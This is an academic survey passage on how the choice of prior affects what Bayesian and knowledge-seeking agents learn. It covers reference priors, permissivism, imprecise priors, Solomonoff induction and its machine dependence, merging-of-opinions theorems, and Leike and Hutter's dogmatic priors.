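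Objective Bayesians disagree even about the prior for a coin's probability of heads, θ. If an agent will toss the coin a set number of times, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)], Jaynes's symmetry argument gives a prior proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and indifference gives a flat prior. After a single head, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss is 3/4 with the Jeffreys prior, 2/3 with the flat prior and 1 with Jaynes's. Jaynes's prior is *improper*, meaning that its total weight is infinite. The posterior is usually proper once the agent has seen both a head and a tail, but nobody can say in bits how far the agent has moved from an improper prior, because such a prior isn't a probability distribution.

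José-Miguel Bernardo's *reference prior* is the rule most closely connected to knowledge-seeking. It is the prior from which an agent should expect to learn the most. One chooses the weights w that maximise the expected information gain,

Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

for a long series of repetitions of some experiment. KL-KSA maximises the same quantity by choosing actions. With a single continuous θ and n observations, where n is large, it is approximately

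½ log [n / (2πe)] + ∫ p(θ) log [√I(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

Only the second part depends on the prior, and that part is greatest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). The reference prior is therefore the Jeffreys prior in ordinary problems with one unknown number. With several unknowns, the two priors can differ, and the statistician has to say which unknown matters most.

For the two coins, the prior with the greatest expected gain from one toss gives A a weight of 0.538, and the gain is 0.148 bits whichever coin the agent holds. As the number of tosses grows, the best weight for A approaches 0.5. Listing coin B twice distorts the prior chosen by indifference, but not the one chosen by this rule. No experiment can tell the copies apart, so the agent expects to learn nothing about which is which, and in the long run the two copies share a weight of 0.5. The rule doesn't determine how to divide that weight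 between them.

| Rule for choosing the prior | Weight on A | Entropy drop after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | +0.350 |
| Equal weights, with B listed twice | 0.333 | +0.236 |
| Maximum entropy over the coin and one toss | 0.409 | +0.442 |
| Maximum entropy over the coin and ten tosses | 0.025 | +0.121 |
| Greatest expected gain from one toss | 0.538 | +0.297 |
| Greatest expected gain from very many tosses | 0.500 | +0.350 |

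Under all of these rules, the tails made the agent more certain. The earlier agent, which gave A a weight of 0.9, became less certain, as does any agent that starts with a weight above 0.691 on A. The rules therefore exclude some priors that a designer might pick on a hunch, but they still give different values for how much the agent learned.

A reference prior is the prior that maximizes expected knowledge gain, which itself depends on the prior. This isn't a vicious circle, because one can calculate the expected gain for every prior and choose the prior with the largest. But it gives the designer an incentive to make the agent ignorant of whatever it is about to observe, which leaves it more to learn without making it any better at learning. Reference priors are also hard to use in practice, because they depend on the experiment, and a knowledge-seeking agent chooses its experiments according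 to its prior. The designer would need to know what the agent is going to do before deciding what it should believe at the start.

### One rational answer or several

There could be a right prior even if nobody has a rule for finding it. *Uniqueness* is the thesis that a given body of evidence makes only one attitude to a proposition rational, and *permissivism* is its denial. Ye (2019) lists factors that permissivists think can make different attitudes rational for people with the same evidence, including their standards, background beliefs, goals and what is at stake for them. In de Canson's terms, uniqueness would make a prior *objectively evaluable*, because if two agents with the same evidence disagreed, at least one would be at fault.

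*Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* distinguishes two kinds of permissivist. Some think that the same evidence can make it rational either to believe or to disbelieve something, while others allow only different degrees of confidence, such as 0.5 and 0.7. Even the milder view makes a difference to knowledge, because it allows the same toss to leave one rational agent more certain and another less certain. Tails reduces the entropy of an agent that starts with 0.5 on coin A, but increases the entropy of one that starts with 0.7 by 0.021 bits.

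White's main argument for uniqueness, from 2005, is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. The juror could then just as well take a pill that induces one of the two beliefs at random. Taking such a pill is no way to find out whether somebody committed a crime, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

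Thomas Kelly replied in 2014 that people can reasonably give different weights to the goals of believing what is true and avoiding error. After the tails, an agent that started with equal priors gives coin B a probability of 0.833. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, the agent should believe that it holds B, since any probability above 0.5 is enough. If a false belief is nine times as bad, the agent needs a probability above 0.9 and should suspend judgment. The probability is 0.833 in both cases, so Kelly's argument is strong for all-or-nothing belief but weaker for the probabilities a Bayesian agent assigns, and the claim about knowledge depends on those probabilities.

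Miriam Schoenfield's reply, also from 2014, suits Bayesian agents better. She argues that people bring different standards to the same evidence and that each has reason to think their own standards the more reliable, so a person who sticks to them isn't choosing at random. For Bayesian agents, this corresponds to the earlier theorem that each agent expects its own weights to be closer to the truth than any others. Suppose that, after the tails, each agent could take a pill that would leave it at random with either its own weights or the other agent's. Neither would take it, because the agent that began with 0.9 on A should expect to lose 0.41 bits by doing so, and the agent that began with equal weights should expect to lose 0.35.

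Christopher Meacham argued in the same year that both White's case against permissive views and his defence of indifference fail. A permissive Bayesian can also say that although many priors are allowed, an agent that has one must then follow Bayes' rule, which taking the pill would break.

These replies defend an agent that already has a prior. But the theorem holds for every coherent prior, including that of the agent that expected a white raven, so an agent's confidence in its own weights is no evidence that the weights are good. The replies also help a designer less than they help a juror. A juror comes to the trial with opinions and standards, but somebody has to give a new agent its prior, so it is fair to ask the designer White's question of why this prior and not another. A designer who has opinions about the coin can pass them on, but the agent's knowledge is then relative to those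 opinions.

If uniqueness is true, every prior except the right one is a mistake, and "up to a choice of prior" means only that we can't say which prior is right. The designer would still have to choose a measure of knowledge. If permissivism is true, there is no single figure for how much the agent has learned, but some results, such as the fivefold rise in the odds on B, will hold for every permissible prior, so the disagreement matters less for them.

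### Keeping a set of priors

Another option is for an agent to use a set of priors instead of choosing one, apply Bayes' rule to each and report the range of the results. Suppose one urn contains five white balls and five black ones, and another contains ten black and white balls in unknown proportions. Indifference gives a probability of 0.5 for drawing a white ball from either. John Maynard Keynes thought this misses a difference, because we know much less about the second urn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Bayesians would represent belief about the second urn by the whole interval from 0 to 1.

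A set of priors avoids false precision, but it can leave basic questions about learning unanswered. If the agent's priors for coin A run from 0.5 to 0.9, its entropy drop after tails is anywhere between −0.471 and +0.350 bits, so we can't tell whether its uncertainty rose or fell. Its belief shift has a narrower range, from 0.344 to 0.451 bits, and is the only one of the two measures that still clearly shows the agent's beliefs changed.

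Choosing actions also becomes harder. The agent expects to gain between 0.062 and 0.148 bits from tossing the unknown coin, depending on the prior. In the maze from earlier, it could instead check a tile for an expected gain of 0.08 bits. The toss is better under some priors and worse under others, so expected information gain no longer ranks the two actions. An agent that compares worst cases would check the tile, but someone has to choose that rule in addition to the priors.

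An observation can also make such an agent's probabilities less precise whatever the result, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair and has no idea whether a sealed box is full, so its probability that the box is full covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A reliable witness who has seen both will tell it either that the coin landed heads if and only if the box is full, or that it landed heads if and only if the box is empty. After the first report, the agent must be as confident of heads as it is that the box is full, and after the second, as confident of heads as it is that the box is empty. The agent therefore knows before it hears the report that its probability of heads will widen from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

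The most serious objection is that a wide enough set of priors can prevent learning altogether. Suppose the agent's set contains every prior that gives both coins some weight. The tails multiply the odds on B by five under each of these priors, but every posterior between 0 and 1 still follows from some prior in the set, and even a million tosses wouldn't narrow that range. If the agent's priors for B run only from 0.1 to 0.9, the tails move the range to between 0.357 and 0.978. The agent then does learn, but only because somebody chose the two limits.

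The statistician Peter Walley found a less restrictive limit in the 1990s. He used a set of priors for a coin of unknown bias. Each prior behaves as if the agent had already seen s tosses, and the priors differ in how many of those imaginary tosses were heads. Before any real toss, their probabilities of heads range from 0 to 1. With s = 2, seven heads in ten tosses narrow the range to between 0.583 and 0.750, and 700 heads in a thousand narrow it to between 0.699 and 0.701. With s = 10, the ranges are 0.350 to 0.850 and 0.693 to 0.703. The agent can therefore begin with no opinion about the next toss and still learn, but how fast it learns depends on s, and neither the coin nor the evidence determines the right s.

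## Does weighting hypotheses by program length remove the arbitrariness?

For each rule so far, the designer has had to supply something before choosing a prior, such as a list of possibilities, a planned experiment or a value for s. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all problems, the universal prior, which is based on program length. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) quotes Li and Vitányi's textbook claim that this "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. If it does, it should also settle which prior to use in judging how much an agent knows.

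### Solomonoff's prior

In the weight 2^(−K(ν)), K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the hypothesis ν, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and it depends on the chosen universal Turing machine. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one millionth. To keep the total weight from exceeding one, the machine must not accept any program that is the beginning of another. If the machine's input bits are chosen by coin tosses, the chance of getting a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). The same sequence of tosses can't begin with two different programs, so these chances can't add up to more than one.

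Random programs lead to the same idea. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that if the machine's input consists of coin tosses, the probability that it prints what the agent has seen matches the mixture's probability up to a constant factor. Hutter presents the prior as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits, so every hypothesis gets some weight, and Occam's razor favours simple explanations, so short programs get more.

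The proposal mostly settles the model class. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other, so the computable hypotheses are the same on all of them. The world may not be computable, though, and Sterkenburg repeats the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not be bound by the computational limits of statisticians. Hutter answers that even in an uncomputable world, the universal mixture will predict almost as well as any mixture that a short program can compute. A smaller problem is that no program can list exactly those hypotheses that never stop predicting. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, therefore also admitted hypotheses that may stop, and somebody has to decide what their missing probability means.

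### The case for it

An agent has seen 1,000 ravens from a population of a million, and all of them were black. If it began with a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens, it now assigns a probability of only 0.1 per cent to the whole population being black. For an infinite population, that probability would stay at zero however many black ravens it saw. Hutter attributes this to the prior, which spreads its weight over a continuous range of proportions and so gives none to exactly 1. If the prior instead puts half its weight on 1, the probability that all ravens are black is 99.9 per cent after 1,000 ravens, even for an infinite population. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, and a good deal to 1 because its program is very short.

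Solomonoff's prior also depends less than a uniform prior on how the problem is described. A uniform prior gives the first raven a probability of 1/2 of being black if the agent records ravens as black or not black, but 1/3 if it records them as black, white or coloured. Hutter argues that the weights under Solomonoff's prior barely depend on the description, because a short program converts one description into the other. But this only keeps each weight within a constant factor. If the conversion takes 20 bits, a hypothesis's weight may change by a factor of about a million.

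The prior also doesn't depend on when somebody thought of a hypothesis. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it, and Bayesians have had trouble saying what prior to give the theory. Hutter gives it 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program, as he does for any other theory. Someone who builds a theory around the data gets no unfair advantage, because the extra detail makes the program longer, which lowers its prior.

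Rathmanner and Hutter also argue, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), that the prior leads to good predictions. They show that in a world without randomness, the probabilities a Bayesian agent assigns to wrong predictions of the next symbol add up to at most the natural logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight. For a world with a 100-bit program, that limit is about 69 under Solomonoff's prior, however long the agent lives.

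Hutter adds that no other reasonable prior can do much better. Suppose a rival prior has a program of 50 bits and gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^(−200). We can then specify the true hypothesis in about 250 bits, using 50 for the rival prior and 200 for a code based on its weights. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives the true hypothesis a weight of at least about 2^(−250). It can't fall far behind any prior that has a short program, and it may be far ahead. This is a good argument for someone who has already accepted a machine, but which programs count as short depends on that machine.

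### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the machine matters. If U and V are universal machines, there is a constant c such that for every hypothesis

|K_U(ν) − K_V(ν)| ≤ c

The constant is the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. Anyone with a short program for U can put the translator in front of it and run it on V. Researchers usually take this as a reason to pick any universal machine and define everything relative to it, as *Law without law* (2017) describes.

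Suppose the translators between two machines are 100 bits long in each direction. A hypothesis's prior weight can then differ between the machines by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, since switching machines can raise one hypothesis's weight and lower the other's.

The effect on prediction is far smaller. Under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's lifetime truth gain in a true environment μ can't exceed K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms, and each percept contributes KL(μ‖ξ) on average. Now let the agent predict a sequence of zeros and ones. At step t, the true probability of a one is p and the mixture's is q. A standard inequality due to Pinsker says that the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is at least 2(p − q)². Adding up over all steps and dividing by two gives

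expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.347 K(μ)

Changing machines adds at most 100 bits to K(μ), so it adds at most 34.7 to this limit.

A simple case shows how the two figures are related. Suppose the true sequence is all 1s, but the agent gives 2^100 times more weight to the hypothesis that every symbol is a fair coin toss than to the truth. Each 1 it sees doubles the odds in favour of the truth, so it needs about 100 observations to change its mind. Until then it gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.5 when it should give 1. Each of these predictions has a squared error of about 0.25, for a total of about 25. The agent gets through this period in a tenth of a second if it makes a thousand observations a second, but takes about a century if it makes one a year.

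The guarantee is also weak when the translator is long. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. An ordinary machine will almost certainly have no short program for a string recording a million coin tosses, so it gives the string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints that string whenever its input is 0, and passes anything after a 1 to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million.

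Sterkenburg points out that if one picks two machines first, the difference between a sequence's complexities on them becomes negligible relative to its length as the sequence grows. But if one starts with a particular sequence, one can find two machines on which its complexity differs by any amount. The second case applies to people who want to know what an agent has learned from a particular history.

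Even a very short translator between machines can affect measures of knowledge. Suppose again that the only hypotheses are coin A, which lands heads nine times in ten, and the fair coin B. If A's program is 3 bits shorter than B's on one machine and 3 bits longer on another, the first machine gives weights of 8/9 to A and 1/9 to B, and the second gives the reverse. After tails, the first agent's entropy rises by 0.458 bits, while the second's falls by 0.338 bits. The choice of machine therefore determines whether the toss makes the agent more or less certain, even though no program's length changes by more than 3 bits.

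Program length doesn't determine how to group hypotheses either. Hutter notes that for prediction it is enough to consider programs without any randomness, because the noisy hypotheses are mixtures of these. But expected information gain depends on the grouping. An agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic treats a fair coin as an endless sequence fixed by some unknown program, so it learns about one bit from every toss. An agent that also has the hypothesis "this is a fair coin" will soon expect to learn almost nothing from another toss. The two agents make nearly the same predictions, but if they act to gain information, only the first will keep watching the coin forever.

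### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say Müller's second machine is rigged. If we could make that judgment precise, we could rule out such machines, or average over all machines and give the rigged ones little weight.

Müller tried the second approach. The rigged machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, since it only needs a 1 in front of each program. The ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one only if it is given the million-bit string. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate. To quantify this, Müller imagined a random walk that starts at a universal machine. The machine is fed a random bit. After reading it, the machine responds to further input like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine. Müller allowed only moves to universal machines and repeated the step indefinitely. If the share of time the walk spends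 at each machine settled at fixed values, whatever the starting point, those values would be natural weights. Such a set of values is called a *stationary distribution*.

Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the walk passes from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the start of the chain has about a 29 per cent chance of following it for ever and never coming back. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

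Some smaller collections of machines have a stationary distribution, but no such collection is uniquely natural. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines in one of them by some computable rule, the new collection also has a stationary distribution, which gives each relabelled string the probability that the original string had. Physically, this changes which string stands for which object, for example which string describes which state of a box of gas. Müller concludes that no similar method can completely remove the dependence on the machine. The theorems cover only this construction, and the argument for the wider conclusion is informal, but it is hard to see how a method that uses only the strings could identify which labels are natural.

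One can also try to rule out rigged machines by requiring short translators to and from some reference machine. As Leike and Hutter note, this only moves the choice to the reference machine. One of the translators between Müller's rigged machine and the ordinary machine needs a million bits, so choosing either machine as the reference rules out the other.

Requiring short translators wouldn't exclude every bad prior. The dogmatic prior from the first section keeps an agent on a fixed course as long as the expected reward from that course exceeds a small ε. This prior comes from a machine that can run the reference machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about 10 bits if ε is 0.001. The translator in the other direction is also short if the fixed course is simple to describe.

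Leike and Hutter also show that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI, the reward-maximising agent with a universal prior. A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it keeps receiving evidence against a bad prior. AIXI's actions affect what it observes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the actions that would reveal the error. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

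### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

One might accept some dependence on the machine if the theory at least explained why simple hypotheses deserve more weight. Sterkenburg doubts that it does. What guarantees that the agent learns is that the mixture never gives any observations x less than a fixed share of the probability that the truth gives them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

An agent will learn to predict in the long run under any prior that gives the truth some weight. A designer could list the hypotheses in an arbitrary order and give the nth a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), and the agent would still learn. Favouring short programs only affects which truths it learns quickly.

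It isn't even clear that these priors express a preference for short programs. That interpretation assumes that the machine is fed fair coin tosses, which make all programs of the same length equally likely. With a biased coin, a program's probability would depend on how many ones it contains as well as on its length. Yet Sterkenburg reports a theorem that, across all universal machines, a biased coin produces exactly the same collection of universal mixtures as a fair one. A mixture that can be described as favoring short programs can therefore also be described in other terms.

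Every prior favours simplicity by some standard. For any prior w, we can design a code in which each hypothesis ν has a description about log [1/w(ν)] bits long, so more probable hypotheses have shorter descriptions. Saying that a prior favours simple hypotheses therefore doesn't rule out any prior unless we also specify the code.

A defender can reply that some codes suit the world better than others, and there is recent evidence of a kind for this. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The researchers set these numbers at random and looked at which functions a network computed. Functions that a common compression method could describe briefly were far more likely, which they suggest helps explain why trained networks do well on real data. They also see a qualitative similarity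 to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important, but sees it as evidence about one particular preference that happens to fit many real problems. If so, the evidence of that fit justifies the preference, and an agent with no experience doesn't have that evidence.

### A prior that nobody can compute

A prior based on program length could explain why we expect a run of zeros to continue, but only if the programs are written in an ordinary language. Neth (2022) begins *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with the hope of such an explanation, and notes that Aron Vallinder suggested a similar argument in a 2012 thesis, *Solomonoff Induction: A Solution to the Problem of the Priors?* In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones for ever". The same reasoning would favour the hypothesis that emeralds stay green over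 the one that they will turn blue after next Tuesday. But in a language with "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command, the second program is shorter, and nothing in the theory makes that language worse than an ordinary one.

Defenders reply, in an argument Vallinder also discusses, that all Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree given enough of the same data, so the choice of language eventually stops mattering. Critics also object that no program can compute a Solomonoff prior, which Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for induction. Defenders reply that programs can approximate one. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies, because the approximations need not come to agree.

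In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that for any prior a program can compute, a program can also produce a sequence that the prior never learns to predict. At each step, the program computes the prior's probability that the next symbol is a one, then writes whichever symbol is less probable, or a zero if there is a tie. The prior therefore never assigns the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. For a prior that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss, the sequence is all zeros. After a million zeros, that prior still assigns a probability of 1/2 to another zero, while another computable prior may have assigned it a probability near 1 since the tenth. Different computable priors can fail on different sequences.

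Acceptable approximations would come to agree if they were all required to miss the same computable patterns, but only because someone had ruled out those patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to rule out none. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the ideal gives little guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine.

Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only tools and the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, just as a calculator works with π although it stores only some of its digits. Neth answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. The comparison with π also fails, because a program can compute π to any desired accuracy, but no program can do that for a Solomonoff prior. If Neth is right, any agent that someone builds has a prior with blind spots,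 and its knowledge is relative to those blind spots as well as to a machine.

Hutter lists the dependence on the machine among the theory's problems and accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. One of Hutter's replies is that translators between natural machines have a reasonable length. That is probably true of the programming languages people use, but Hutter has a generous standard for a reasonable constant, which allows 100 and "maybe even 2^30". A translator of 2^30 bits would add about 370 million to the limit on squared error.

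The better reply is Hutter's suggestion to give the agent all of our scientific knowledge first, so that any sensible choice of machine leads to similar predictions afterwards. This should work well for most practical questions, since a library of science is much longer than any likely translator between machines. It can't help with hypotheses that fit the whole library equally well. The records to date are just as probable if emeralds turn blue next Tuesday as if they stay green, so the odds between these two hypotheses are still those set by the choice of machine. The agent would also begin with less to learn, and its measured gain would depend on which books the designer had included.

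## Does enough evidence make the choice of prior and model class unimportant?

Hutter's suggestion to start an agent with all of our scientific knowledge relies on an old defence of Bayesian learning. Since the 1950s, subjective Bayesians have answered the charge that their priors are arbitrary by citing theorems showing that a prior's influence fades as evidence accumulates. These theorems are strongest for a passive observer, which has no control over what it observes.

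### Merging of opinions

Three observers watch a coin without knowing its probability of heads. The first starts as if it had already seen one head and one tail, which amounts to a flat prior. The second starts as if it had seen 18 heads and 2 tails, and the third as if it had seen 1.8 million heads and 200,000 tails. The coin then lands heads 4 times in the first 10 tosses and 490 times in the first 1,000. The table gives each observer's probability of heads on the next toss.

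| Starts as if it had seen | Before any toss | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.490 |
| 18 heads, 2 tails | 0.900 | 0.733 | 0.498 |
| 1.8 million heads, 200,000 tails | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The first two observers disagree by 0.4 at the start and by only 0.008 after 1,000 tosses. The third has hardly changed its view, but it will also come to agree with them if the tosses go on long enough.

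David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Let P and Q be two observers' probabilities for everything that might happen. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the condition is that P gives some probability to every event to which Q gives some. Then, with probability one according to Q,

max |P(event | data) − Q(event | data)| → 0, taken over all future events

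If the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers can be sure that they will come to agree. Each pair of the three coin observers meets the condition in both directions, because none of the three rules out any range of biases.

When one observer considers more hypotheses than the other, one can be sure that they will eventually agree while the other can't. Suppose P gives some weight to both coin A, which lands heads nine times in ten, and the fair coin B, while Q is certain that the coin is B. Q can be sure that their predictions will converge, but P can't, because if the coin is A, Q will always give heads a probability of 0.5.

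If Q is the true process instead of a second observer, the theorem becomes a result about learning the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, explain that an agent meets the condition if its prior holds a "grain of the truth", meaning that it gives the true hypothesis positive weight, however small. The observer with the flat prior doesn't meet the condition, because a flat prior gives no weight to any exact bias, just as it gave none to all ravens being black. The observer's probabilities for the next toss still approach the true ones, which Sterkenburg and de Heide call *weak merger*.

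Agents who come to agree about the coin can still differ in how much they have learned. Suppose the coin is B, and two agents start with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 on it. After enough tosses, both are practically certain of B. The first agent's lifetime truth gain is then 3.322 bits and the second's is 1 bit, and no further evidence will change these totals. Their lifetime entropy drops are 0.469 bits and 1 bit, so by that measure the second agent has learned more. Enough evidence therefore removes the prior's influence on how much an agent still has to learn, but not its influence on how much the agent has learned.

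### How long it takes

The theorem puts no limit on how many tosses convergence takes. After a million tosses with 49 per cent heads, the third observer would still give heads a probability of 0.763. For any number of tosses, there is a prior that gives weight to the truth but has not converged on it by then. Leike and Hutter point out the same weakness in Solomonoff's prior. If the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

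A defender can reply that the number of tosses needed to overcome the prior odds grows only with their logarithm. When the coin is B, each toss adds an average of 0.737 bits to the log odds of B over A. Prior odds of a million to one against B amount to about 20 bits, so roughly 27 tosses are enough to cancel them.

This reply works well when the hypotheses make clearly different predictions. If the rival hypothesis is instead a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501, each toss adds only about 0.000003 bits of evidence, and overcoming the same odds takes about 7 million tosses. Before a defender can promise agreement by a certain date, someone has to choose limits on how lopsided the priors may be and how similar the hypotheses may be.

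### By whose lights?

Another family of convergence theorems covers any question about the whole future sequence of observations. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian agent must be certain that its probability for a "yes" will approach 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this counts against Bayesianism, because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. (Orgulity is an old word for pride.)

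Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and an agent has to judge whether they will all be zeros from some point on. It gives half its prior to the hypothesis that every bit is a fair coin toss. It divides the other half among hypotheses in which the first n bits are random and the rest are zeros, with weights of 1/4 for n = 0, 1/8 for n = 1, and so on. The actual sequence has ones at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, each two more than double the one before, and zeros everywhere else.

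Just before the fourth bit, the agent's probability of a "yes" is 0.58. The 1 at position 4 cuts it to 0.06. Five 0s bring it back to 0.57, the 1 at position 10 cuts it to 0.001, and eleven more 0s bring it back to 0.57. The right answer is "no", but the agent will keep changing its mind forever. Before it saw any bits, it was certain that it would not do this.

Belot shows that for questions of this kind, every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. A prior is open-minded if no finite amount of data settles the agent's opinion for good, and the sequences on which such a prior fails form a topologically "large" set. This sense of "large" can be understood through a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the agent's opinion swing back and forth forever.

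But topological size may be a poor guide to what an agent should expect. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando mentions that the set of sequences in which the share of ones approaches one half is topologically small. If topological size were the right standard, we should expect the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin not to approach one half. Zaffora Blando also cites Brian Skyrms's reply to sceptics about such theorems, which is that the agent's probabilities are its beliefs, so it makes no sense to ask why it should believe that it isn't in a case to which it gives probability zero. This shows that a coherent agent can't be a sceptic about its own learning, but as Zaffora Blando says, it gives no outside guarantee that the agent will succeed.

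Other replies change the theory. The convergence theorems assume *countable additivity*, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga argues that Bayesians who don't accept this assumption are free to doubt that they will reach the truth. In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues reply that allowing this doubt has a serious drawback. Some priors Elga's approach allows have a positive probability of leading the agent to become certain of something false, and the agent can't tell this apart from becoming certain of a truth.

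Simon Huttegger takes a more moderate view in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), treating convergence as a claim about large but finite numbers of observations. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) keeps the standard assumptions but adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. Agents can then assign a real chance of failure to exactly those questions that finite evidence can't approximate.

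Belot's objection has less force in the set-up Aslanides uses, where the model class is countable and the truth has positive weight. A passive observer's predictions then merge with probability one under the *true* process as well as under the agent's own beliefs. The agent watching the bits fails because its prior gives no weight to the rule that generates them. A universal prior would include that rule, but by Belot's argument it must fail on other sequences.

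Evidence may not lead an agent to the truth if its prior gives weight to hypotheses near the truth but not to the truth itself. Belot describes a 1963 result by David Freedman about processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent's prior can give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, and the agent can still become ever more certain of one particular falsehood as evidence accumulates. This can't happen when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die.

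### When a prior discourages the test

An agent that chooses its actions can fail to correct its prior even when that prior gives the truth positive weight, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows.

Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let π be any policy that a program can compute. Leike and Hutter add a hypothesis ν that makes exactly the same predictions as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν predicts a reward of 0 for ever after. The new prior combines the two in the ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is a small number, so the weights after rescaling are

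w(ν) = 1 / (1 + ε) and w(ξ) = ε / (1 + ε)

If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99 per cent of the weight. While the agent follows π, every percept is equally probable under ν and ξ, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their weights, even after a billion steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π gives the agent at best about a 1 per cent chance of receiving 1 for ever, which is worth just under 0.01. The agent therefore keeps to π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

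In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The agent follows a policy π and never tries anything else. If π predicts every third bit correctly, the agent's average reward is 1/3, though guessing at random would average 1/2. Its estimate of π's reward becomes accurate, and it is wrong only about what would happen if it did something else.

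The trick doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the threat of lifelong punishment can't deter it. It also fails if every environment in the model class lets the agent get from any situation to any other, so that no punishment is permanent, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older. One can also make the agent explore more, as Lattimore's BayesExp does, but Leike and Hutter warn that it then has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

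Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program for their modified machine begins with m arbitrary bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before they take effect. Every scrambling is equally likely, so the agent expects the same reward from every action throughout its life.

### Can a dogmatic prior hold back a knowledge seeker?

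A similar prior could make a knowledge seeker expect some actions to end all learning. Leike and Hutter's theorem is about reward, so the answer for a knowledge seeker has to come from the definition of KL-KSA, the agent that maximises expected information gain.

Suppose KL-KSA sits at a table with a coin that it thinks is equally likely to be A or B. A card away from the table shows which of 100 tiles in a maze hides a prize, which is 6.64 bits of information. The policy π is to stay and toss the coin. Every ordinary hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions as long as the agent stays, but under the twin, the agent's senses will go blank for good if it leaves. The twins have 99.9 per cent of the weight, and no toss can change that.

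The agent still has two reasons to leave. It would find out whether the threat is real, which is worth 0.011 bits, the entropy of a 99.9 per cent belief. It would also have a 0.1 per cent chance of reading the card, which adds 0.007 bits. Leaving is therefore worth 0.018 bits, while the first toss is worth 0.147 bits, so the agent tosses first.

But the agent can gain at most 1 bit from the coin, and the amount left tends to shrink with each toss. If the agent discounts later gains by 1 per cent per step, it loses 1 per cent of 0.018 bits by leaving one step later. It leaves once it expects to gain less than that from the next toss. If the coin is A, it leaves after about 23 tosses. Making the threat a thousand times more credible, so that its weight rounds to 99.9999 per cent, only delays the departure to about the 40th toss.

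The argument works for any policy if the agent discounts at a constant rate and its prior has finite entropy, because the expected gain from its best plan then approaches zero. If the agent never tested the threat, the test would remain worth 0.011 bits, and its best plan would always be worth at least that much. The agent must therefore test the threat eventually. This argument does not apply to a reward-driven agent, because the same act can earn the same reward repeatedly, whereas an agent can learn a fact only once.

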